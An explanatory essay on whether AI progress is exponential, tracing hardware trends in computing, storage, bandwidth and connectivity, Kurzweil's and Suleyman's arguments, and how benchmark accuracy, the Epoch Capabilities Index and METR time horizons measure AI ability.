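# Is AI progress exponential, and when can trend lines forecast it?

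## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a curve fitted to past data. Engineers have long used it to plan around computer hardware, whose price, speed and capacity often follow smooth curves. Forecasters now apply it to artificial intelligence. Some plot training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others plot scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Most of these plots follow frontier models, the most capable ones at any given date.

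Many people who look at such plots conclude that AI is growing exponentially, meaning by the same percentage in each equal period. The academic paper *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "unprecedented exponential growth across multiple dimensions". Using a doubling time of seven months, it projects that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but it leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. In the business press, Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI now drives change faster than people can keep up.

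Growth that follows a known curve should make the future easier to predict, yet people often cite the same growth as the reason nobody can predict it.

### The argument in steps

A common form of the argument runs as follows:

1. Storage, bandwidth, computing power and connectivity have all grown exponentially.
2. AI depends on these four technologies.
3. AI will therefore advance exponentially too.
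4. Nobody can say precisely what it will do.

Step 1 is measurement. A growth rate describes a particular quantity over particular years, so "storage" needs a unit, such as total capacity or capacity per dollar, and a start and end date. Rates can also differ considerably between quantities. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) put yearly growth at 58% for general-purpose computing, 28% for two-way telecommunication and 23% for storage.

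Step 2 supports the claim only if these technologies are the main limit on AI progress. If researchers mostly lack good training data or good ideas, cheaper hardware will help them less.

Step 3 assumes that the hardware trends will continue and that ability responds to hardware in a particular way. The second assumption matters because the same hardware trend can produce different kinds of growth in ability. Suppose computing power doubles every year. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it also doubles every year. If it rises with the square root of computing power, it doubles every two years, which is slower but still exponential. But if each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of ability, then ability gains the same amount every year and its graph is a straight line. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective compute, which counts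 better methods as well as more hardware, may produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth "or anything in-between". The paper adds that if AI systems speed up AI research, growth could become faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three, so it needs its own evidence. Which evidence would count depends on what "precisely" means.

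### Exponential growth, doubling time and the logistic curve

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double whatever its size. For a yearly growth rate *r*, the doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + *r*. For growth of 58% a year, that is 0.693 / 0.457, or 1.52 years, about 18 months. The technology blog The Technium converts the other two rates from Hilbert and López in the same way, to 34 months for telecommunication and 40 for storage. A popular shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage, works for slow growth such as interest on savings, but at 58% it gives about 14 months, which is too short.

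We can also convert a doubling time into an annual growth factor. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles 12/7 times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/7, or about 3.3.

Nothing in the definition requires growth to be fast. A savings account at 2% grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years.

An exponential curve looks flat for a long time on an ordinary graph and then very steep. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Doubling from 1 to 2 covers the same distance on this scale as doubling from 500 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the growth rate.

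A logistic curve (also called a sigmoid or S-curve) describes growth towards a ceiling. If *x* is the quantity and *K* the ceiling, the speed of growth at any moment is *r* · *x* · (1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is now the growth rate at the very start. While *x* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exponential. As *x* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero. The turning point comes halfway to the ceiling. After it, each period adds less than the one before.

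The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with a logistic curve that starts out growing at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000. The "doublings" columns give the height of each curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Exponential | Doublings | Logistic | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 60.2 | 5.9 |
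| 8 | 256 | 8 | 204 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 506 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 | 804 | 9.7 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 14 | 943 | 9.9 |

In year 6 the logistic curve is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide. By year 10 it is at half the exponential's value, and by year 14 about a seventeenth. Someone with only the first six years of data could hardly tell which curve fit better, yet the two would give very different forecasts.

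Extrapolating a trend is simple. MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004) noted that a $400 iPod, Apple's music player, held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 20 gigabytes early the next year. Twenty more yearly doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so the article calculated that a pocket device would hold 20 million gigabytes twenty years later. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast depends on two observations a year apart and on the condition that the yearly doubling "holds up".

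### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the fullest early statement of the argument in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that progress speeds up through feedback, because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He thought most forecasters missed this because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. They assumed that the coming decades would bring change at the current pace, which he called the "intuitive linear" view.

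Kurzweil's favourite illustration was the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read all of human DNA within fifteen years. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil (2005) recalled that after ten years the project had finished only 2% of the work and its critics felt vindicated. But the amount of DNA sequenced was doubling every year, and seven doublings are enough to get from 1% to 100%.

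Kurzweil collected many such series. His 2001 essay covers computing speed per dollar, computer memory, magnetic storage, communications, the number of internet hosts, DNA sequencing and the shrinking size of machines. In a later talk, summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he also showed graphs of bandwidth, internet traffic and supercomputer power, and said that everything in information technology doubled every 12 to 15 months.

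Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers spanning a century. The points on his logarithmic graph bent upwards. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He explained the bend with a simple model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. *W* therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, so both grow exponentially. He then assumed that spending on computing also grows exponentially. The extra spending adds to knowledge faster each year, so the percentage growth rate itself rises and growth becomes faster than exponential.

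Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology eventually stops, just as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply only until they have eaten the food. He expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to follow an S-curve and end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology in a series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argued that as each technology approached its limit, engineers had more reason to develop another, so the successive S-curves together formed a continuing exponential. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He wrote that matter and energy do set a final limit, but that computing would not approach it in the twenty-first century.

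So the argument depends on a successor always arriving on time. Kurzweil inferred this from four earlier transitions and his general theory that biological and technological evolution accelerates.

He estimated that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, but he called such capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He thought the software would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design. That is an extra premise between steps 2 and 3, and the shorter versions of the argument usually leave it out.

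Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could not say whether Google's shares would be higher in three years or which wireless standard would win. But he said he could give a figure for the cost of computing in 2010 or of sequencing a unit of DNA in 2012, and it was "likely to be quite accurate". In a published lecture, Kurzweil (2006) compared technology to a gas, whose overall properties are highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. On this view, the overall trend continues despite recessions and the failure of individual companies and products.

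### Suleyman's version, built on training compute

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later moved to Microsoft, makes a current version of the claim from a narrower starting point, the growth of training compute. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that training compute grew from about 10^14 operations for early deep learning models in 2010 to over 10^26 for the largest models of 2025. That is a trillion-fold increase, or about 40 doublings, one every four and a half months.

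Suleyman's essay treats the older technologies as parts of a single machine. A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so faster chips need faster memory and faster links between them. Nvidia's leading AI chip went from 312 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion in 2024. Memory bandwidth rose about fourfold while processing power rose about eightfold. Suleyman calls the growth in bandwidth "not quite exponential", but it may well be exponential in the strict sense, with a longer doubling time. The links between machines doubled in speed from 2018 to 2022 and again by 2025, and developers connected more and more chips.

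Suleyman expects effective compute to grow another thousandfold by the end of 2028. That means ten doublings in under three years, or one about every three months, which is faster than the past growth in training compute that he cites. Better methods could account for the difference, since he also cites research in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. He names energy as a constraint and expects cheaper renewable power to ease it.

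Suleyman infers ability directly from compute. If the compute trend continues, he writes, "so does progress in AI", and the abilities it produces "seem quite easy to predict". He predicts nearly human-level agents that can write code for projects lasting weeks or months. Kurzweil had to explain separately where the software would come from, whereas Suleyman can point to fifteen years in which larger training runs and better models arrived together. He still has to assume that this will continue, and he disagrees with step 4 entirely.

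### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call the future of AI unpredictable may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that nobody knows what **level** a given measure will reach by a given date. Exponential growth makes this uncertainty worse because small errors in the rate compound. Suppose two forecasters agree that a quantity is growing exponentially, but one thinks it doubles every six months and the other thinks every eight. Over four years, the first expects 256-fold growth and the second expects 64-fold, a fourfold disagreement. Over eight years, the disagreement grows to sixteenfold.

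They may mean that the **kind** of ability is unknown. A rising score or operation count does not show what the next model will be able to do. Similarly, the iPod article worked out the storage but could only guess that people might use it for films and books. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a much stronger claim of this type in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he described the creation of minds greater than human ones as a point where "our old models must be discarded".

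Or they may mean that the **date of a break** is unknown. Growth may level off, or a breakthrough may speed it up, and the fitted curve does not predict either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this as the main limitation of trend extrapolation, which assumes continuity. Researchers can also disagree about whether a break has already happened. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to data that the evaluation group METR had read as exponential, and concluded that the turning point had already passed.

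"Exponential" describes how one measured quantity grows. Someone can call growth exponential without knowing anything about which abilities will appear, and while giving a wide range for the quantity's level some years ahead. If they claim only that growth has been exponential so far, they also don't need to know when the trend will break. But a forecast that growth will stay exponential until 2035 rules out a break before then.

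The two ideas contradict each other only in their strongest forms. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, distinguished the belief that smooth curves let people date the arrival of new technologies "with fair precision" from the belief that the world after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable. He pointed out that anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of such AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the second belief. Milder versions, that change accelerates and that smarter minds would make the future stranger, support each other.

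## How storage, bandwidth, computing and connectivity grew

Hilbert and López measured storage, telecommunication and computing worldwide over the same years, 1986 to 2007, so the three growth rates can be compared fairly. They covered 60 technologies, including paper, vinyl records and X-ray film as well as hard disks, phones and supercomputers.

Hilbert and López (2012) explained their method in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*. For each technology, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of each device, then added up the results. They measured computing in instructions per second, and storage and communication in optimally compressed bits. These are the bits that remain after the best available compression, so a wasteful file format did not count as extra information.

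They measured storage as installed capacity, since they had no reliable figures on how full the world's disks were, but they measured telecommunication as the traffic that networks actually carried. If every internet subscription had run at its promised speed all day in 2007, the networks would have carried 13.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), 200 times the roughly 0.068 zettabytes that the main networks did carry.

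Over 21 years, the growth rates in the 2011 paper compound as follows:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | about 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | about 180-fold |
| Stored information | 23% | 3.3 years | about 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 11.9 years | about 3.4-fold |

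Computing grew nearly 200 times as much as storage, though both grew exponentially. Broadcasting only kept pace with the world economy.

When Hilbert and López updated their data in 2012, the annual growth rate rose to 61% for computing and 25% for storage. Over 21 years, these small corrections raise the multiple for computing from 15,000 to 22,000 and the one for storage from 77 to about 108. They also reported growth of 86% a year for computers built into other machines, including graphics processors, the type of chip that AI developers later adopted. General-purpose computers' share of the world's computing capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007, so computing followed at least two different growth curves.

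### Computing

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made since 1959. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic paper. He extended the line from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. That forecast came true, but in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Many people quote 18 months instead, the doubling time that Moore's colleague David House gave for chip speed. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold.

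Moore's revised rate has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor of 2024 has 208 billion, on two joined pieces of silicon. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. At least by this count, the law has continued past 2019, the year by which Kurzweil expected it to end, though designers now reach such numbers partly by using more silicon.

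The benefit users got from the extra transistors did change. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors while keeping the power per unit of chip area constant. Manufacturers could then pack in more transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. But very small transistors leak current, and the leakage produced more heat than Dennard's rule allowed for. By about 2005 the rule no longer held, and clock speeds had levelled off at around 3.5 billion steps per second.

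Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had analysed this problem in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job must run in sequence, *n* cores speed it up by a factor of 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*). When a tenth of the job is sequential, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Jobs that apply the same operation to a large amount of data are much easier to divide, and training an AI model is largely this kind of job.

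Energy efficiency slowed as well. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, gathered data on computers built from 1946 to 2009 and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. Later analysis of the years after 2000 gave a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Efficiency improves about 80-fold in a decade at the first rate and 14-fold at the second. The slowdown began during the period Koomey studied, but it affected only the last few years, so a single trend line fitted to all 63 years barely reflected it.

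### Storage

The best-known storage trend concerns areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, published in 2005, named the trend after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. The article called Moore's law, at 18 months per doubling, "a snail's pace" by comparison, but its main evidence implied the same rate for disks. Density had grown 1,000-fold in about 15 years, which is ten doublings, or one every 18 months.

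The article's own figures show that the rate had not been steady before then either. Adding the density that Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, give for 2025 completes the series:

| Period | Bits per square inch | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 2,000 to about 100 million | 50,000-fold | 26 months |
| 1990–2005 | about 100 million to 110 billion | 1,100-fold | 18 months |
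| 2005–2025 | 110 billion to 2,130 billion | 19-fold | 56 months |

Kryder's law describes the middle row. If that pace had continued for twenty more years, disks would now store about 500 times as much per square inch as they do. Most of the slowdown came after about 2010. Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work on tape storage at IBM, estimate that density grew 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025, doubling about every eight and a half years.

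Kryder's own forecasts went wrong in the same way. In 2005 he expected 400 to 500 billion bits per square inch within four years, and the densest laptop disks of 2009 stored about 400 billion. In 2009 he extended growth of 40% a year to 2020 and concluded that a small drive with two platters (the spinning disks inside it) would hold 40 terabytes and cost about $40. The Register (2014) pointed out that most such drives held 500 gigabytes per platter, so density would have to grow about fortyfold in six years, which it said would not happen. The two-platter laptop drives on sale in 2020 held 2 terabytes.

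The cause was physical, since heat makes the magnetised areas unstable as they shrink. The industry already had a successor in principle, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which uses a more stable material and warms each spot with a laser just before writing to it. A 2008 Seagate roadmap scheduled HAMR for 2009, but Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, reports that Seagate has shipped it in quantity only since early 2025. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. HAMR did arrive, but sixteen years late, and growth stayed slow in the meantime. Rosenthal thinks HAMR could now speed up growth considerably.

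The density of flash memory, which stores data in chips, grew faster, at 31% a year from 2012 to 2025, because manufacturers stacked the storage cells vertically and put several bits in each. Flash now holds almost nine times as much per square inch as disk, but Lauhoff and Shahidi put its cost at about $70 per terabyte, against $15 for disk. A manager at Western Digital, a large disk maker, estimated that 81% of installed data-centre capacity was still on disk (Rosenthal, 2025, *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*).

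Disk prices, which had fallen as density rose, began to fall more slowly and then increased. For about thirty years the cost of disk storage fell by 30 to 40% a year. From 2012 to 2025 it fell by 13% a year, which halves the cost every five years. Then AI companies began buying storage faster than manufacturers could supply it, and by September 2025 buyers of large disks faced waits of over a year. A year later, both disks and flash drives had doubled in price, according to Shanklin (2026), *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. That doubling cancels five years of price declines at the 2012–2025 rate. In this case rapid growth in AI made storage expensive, whereas the usual argument is that cheap storage is a cause of AI progress.

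### Bandwidth

Jakob Nielsen, a web usability expert, proposed in 1998 that a high-end home user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. He started from the modem he had used in 1984, which carried 300 bits a second. Growth of 50% a year from there gives about 2.2 billion bits a second in 2023. By then, several American companies were selling home connections of 5 billion bits a second or more, so Nielsen's law has held up for high-end home users.

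Nielsen's rate describes the fastest connections on sale, which can improve much more quickly than total use grows. From 1986 to 2007, that rate would have multiplied speed about 5,000-fold, while Hilbert and López found that the world's telecommunication traffic grew 180-fold.

Edholm's law extends the idea to wireless networks. Phil Edholm, an executive at the telecommunications company Nortel, argued in 2004 that wired and wireless speeds both double about every 18 months, with wireless some years behind. The peak speeds that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, set for successive mobile standards offer a rough check. They were 2 million bits a second for the third generation (around 2000), 1 billion for the fourth (around 2010) and 20 billion for the fifth (around 2020). Speeds therefore rose 10,000-fold in twenty years, doubling about every 18 months,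 which matches Edholm's rate. But they rose 500-fold in the first decade and only 20-fold in the second, so the doubling time lengthened from about 13 months to 28.

Those peak speeds are also a poor guide to ordinary service. ITU (2026) estimates that fifth-generation networks reach 59% of the world's people, but only 4% of people in low-income countries. The average mobile broadband subscription in high-income countries carries 20 gigabytes a month, which would take eight seconds to transfer at the standard's peak speed.

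### Connectivity

The number of people online has an obvious ceiling, unlike disk density or transistor counts. ITU puts it at 6.3 billion in 2026, or 76% of the world's population, up about 3% from 6.1 billion the year before. If everyone still offline joined, the total would rise by less than a third. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, so most of the remaining growth has to come from places where service is scarce or expensive.

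In the 1990s the number of internet users appeared to be growing at a steady exponential rate. Gordon Bell's *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk from the late 1990s, noted that the number was doubling every year and calculated that it would pass the world's population around 2003. Bell, a computer designer who had run research and development at Digital Equipment Corporation for 23 years, knew this was impossible and suggested that cars, cameras and light switches might make up the difference. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT expected a billion users by 2000, and Bell bet him $1,000 that he was wrong. The total reached a billion around 2005.

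Someone fitting a logistic curve to internet use can set the ceiling in advance from a population table. This is rare, because for most technologies the ceiling has to be estimated from the same data as the rest of the curve.

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, proposed that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, a relationship known as Metcalfe's law. The reasoning is that *n* users can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections. The law relates value to size, not to time, so it cannot show that either will grow exponentially, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that connectivity grows explosively. If the number of users levels off, so does the value.

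Squaring the number of users is also open to dispute, because most possible pairs of users will never want to communicate. Some critics have proposed *n* log *n* instead. Connecting everyone still offline would raise the internet's value by about 74% under Metcalfe's formula, but by about 33% under the critics' formula.

### Why such trends last, and why they slow

Chips suit exponential improvement unusually well because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and more parts can do more computing. To fit twice as many into the same area, engineers need to reduce each part's length and width by only about 30%, and then they can try to do it again. A car has no comparable structure. Doubling its fuel efficiency six times would let it travel about 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, and no known design would achieve that.

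Computing progress requires better chips, but also that the rest of the computer keeps up with them and that the market for them grows. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years, so manufacturers need ever larger sales to pay for each new one. For decades, sales grew enough to pay for the next generation of chips, which then made new uses possible and increased sales further.

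Shared expectations also helped sustain Moore's law. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require and when. Makers of materials, machinery and design software worked to those dates, knowing that their competitors were doing the same. The forecast became partly a plan, and it held partly because thousands of companies acted on it. But planning could not remove physical obstacles. The disk industry's roadmaps included heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which still arrived years later than planned.

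Keeping up a constant rate of growth can also take more and more effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at a steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. A forecaster who looks only at the trend line would not see how much its continuation depends on spending.

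Disk makers lost that support. They shipped about 650 million drives in 2010, their peak, before flash took over much of the market for small devices. Lower sales spread fixed costs over fewer drives and left less money for research just as the next step in density was becoming harder, so the physical and commercial limits made each other worse.

### Whether people foresaw the quantities better than the uses

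Bell's talk only partly supports the common view that people in computing predicted the numbers well and the uses badly. He chose his examples to amuse as well as instruct, so they cannot be used to estimate how often predictions were right, but they do show several ways in which predictions went wrong.

Some forecasts of quantities were very good. Bell observed that the most expensive supercomputers had become 2,000 times faster between 1987 and 1997. He attributed a factor of 100 to Moore's law, 2 to higher spending and 10 to the switch to mass-produced microprocessors. He used similar reasoning to judge that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second was possible by 2010. IBM's Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008.

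Other forecasts were poor. In 1972 Bell expected chips to improve for six more years and then level off. He later explained that an engineer working on three-year product cycles could see only two products ahead. In another forecast he overestimated progress. He assumed that the capacity of memory chips would double every 18 months from 1972, and calculated that a single memory would hold 40 gigabytes in 2010. The largest memory chips made that year held 4 gigabits, so he was at least ten times too high even if he meant gigabits. The actual doubling time was about 21 months, and over 38 years the three-month difference was enough to produce a tenfold error.

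People often predicted correctly how technology would be used but got the date wrong. In 1960 Bell was sure that speech recognition would arrive by 1980, and later called it a 40-year problem. In 1996 he bet that videophones would be in wide use by 2001, but soon expected to lose. In 1981 an AT&T executive thought digital telephone lines would be everywhere by 1985. Bell concluded from long experience that bandwidth arrives "more slowly than anyone can ever predict".

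The World Wide Web was a different kind of forecasting failure. Internet use had been growing exponentially for years, but hardly anyone anticipated the Web, which would keep it growing. In 1995 Bob Lucky, a vice president of the research company Bellcore, asked, "If we couldn't predict the Web, what good are we?" The engineer Vannevar Bush had described something similar in 1945, a store of documents joined by links, but Bell noted that none of the technology Bush imagined for it turned out as he expected.

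Kryder did the reverse. He knew more than almost anyone about how much a small disk would hold, but he admitted that "we completely missed seeing the iPod coming". He then predicted that the average American would soon regularly use 10 to 20 disk drives, in phones, cameras and cars, as small disks replaced flash memory. The Register noted that flash replaced small disks instead. Knowing how fast disk capacity was growing hadn't helped him predict which technology would suit a phone.

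### What the record supports in forecasts of AI

Hardware trends have been fairly reliable for forecasts a few years ahead. When a hardware quantity has grown steadily for a long time, products already in development will usually continue the trend for another generation or two. Kryder's four-year forecast of disk density was sound, but his eleven-year forecast of capacity was twenty times too high. Longer forecasts need a range of growth rates, and the storage record suggests that the range should be wide, since the doubling time for disk density went from 18 months to more than eight years while density kept growing.

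This record is weaker evidence that technologies in general improve quickly, because the famous examples became famous by improving quickly. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy think tank, summarised research by Singh, Triulzi and Magee that used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 areas of technology. The estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatments to 288.8% for one type of network software. More than 60% of the areas improved by less than 12.5% a year, which means a doubling time of about six years or longer. Individual figures may be well off because they are estimated from patents, but the broad pattern is clear enough. Moore's law describes a technology near the top of the list, so it is not a typical case from which to reason about AI.

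AI arguably belongs near the top because it is an information technology, but even within that group, results have been mixed. In 2005, a forecaster could have chosen either transistor counts or disk density as a model of durable growth, since both had decades of data behind them. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, while disk density fell 500-fold short of its trend by 2025. The rapid growth in disk density behind Kryder's law had lasted fifteen years by 2005, as long as the period covered by Suleyman's series for training compute.

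## Choosing what to measure

Nobody can count AI ability the way engineers count transistors on a chip, so anyone who wants to plot AI progress must first construct a measure, and the shape of the curve depends partly on that choice. The same growth can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. If a loudspeaker's power grows tenfold every minute, its sound level rises by 10 decibels every minute, so a graph of the power curves steeply upwards while a graph of the decibels is a straight line.

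Forecasts of AI often rely on benchmark accuracy, the Epoch Capabilities Index or the time horizon. Accuracy has levelled off on one benchmark after another, while the index has risen in roughly a straight line and the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially.

### Accuracy on a benchmark

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. It cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The score more than tripled, and increasing it by the same factor again would give an impossible 149%.

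In practice the usable range is even narrower. Faulty questions put the real ceiling of some benchmarks below 100%, and guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, this tends to happen within one to three years. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. OpenAI's GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Each benchmark therefore tracks progress only while models are within its range of difficulty, and its scores tend to follow an S-curve. When the curve flattens, models may still be improving on problems harder than those in the benchmark.

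Converting accuracy into odds removes the ceiling. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, so a gain of nine percentage points multiplies the odds by eleven. Because odds have no upper limit, they can grow exponentially, and when they do, their logarithm rises in a straight line. Both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon use this conversion.

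### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method was designed to compare models released years apart, which have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Examiners face a similar problem when students take different exams, and they solve it with a set of statistical methods called item response theory.

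Ho and colleagues give each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They then assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies its odds by e^*α*, so scores rise quickly as models improve when the slope, *α*, is steep. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two equally difficult benchmarks. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML.

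The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The method can compare two models that took different tests if other models link them. For example, if models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one, it can compare A with C through B. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time.

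Even so, the points lay close to a straight line. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

The zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between scores are informative but ratios are not. GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C.

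Ho and colleagues also tested the straight line as a forecast. Using only models released before September 2024, they extended the trend over the following year. They chose that cut-off to fall just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, so this was a hard test. The forecast fell slightly short of what happened, probably because of reasoning models. Every model that set a new record after the cut-off was of this kind.

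But the average of 0.55 may combine two different rates. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, the best fit had it bend in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The evidence for a real change is moderate, since their procedure for detecting accelerations also detected one in 38% of simulated cases where none had occurred. The rate may have changed again since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

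The index also assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, but Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. The results also depend on which tests are included. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, it would count double without any new data.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI ability in human working time. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each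 attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. With a little rearrangement, its formula is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. So *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. For any other probability *p*, the horizon is *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). The 80% horizon is therefore *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*).

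Take a model with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.67, or 1.2 hours. The formula gives these chances of success for tasks of different lengths:

| Time a human needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The 50% horizon is ten times as long as the 80% horizon, so a forecast has to state which one it uses. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails almost one in five tasks that take a person an hour. Its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds by the formula, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

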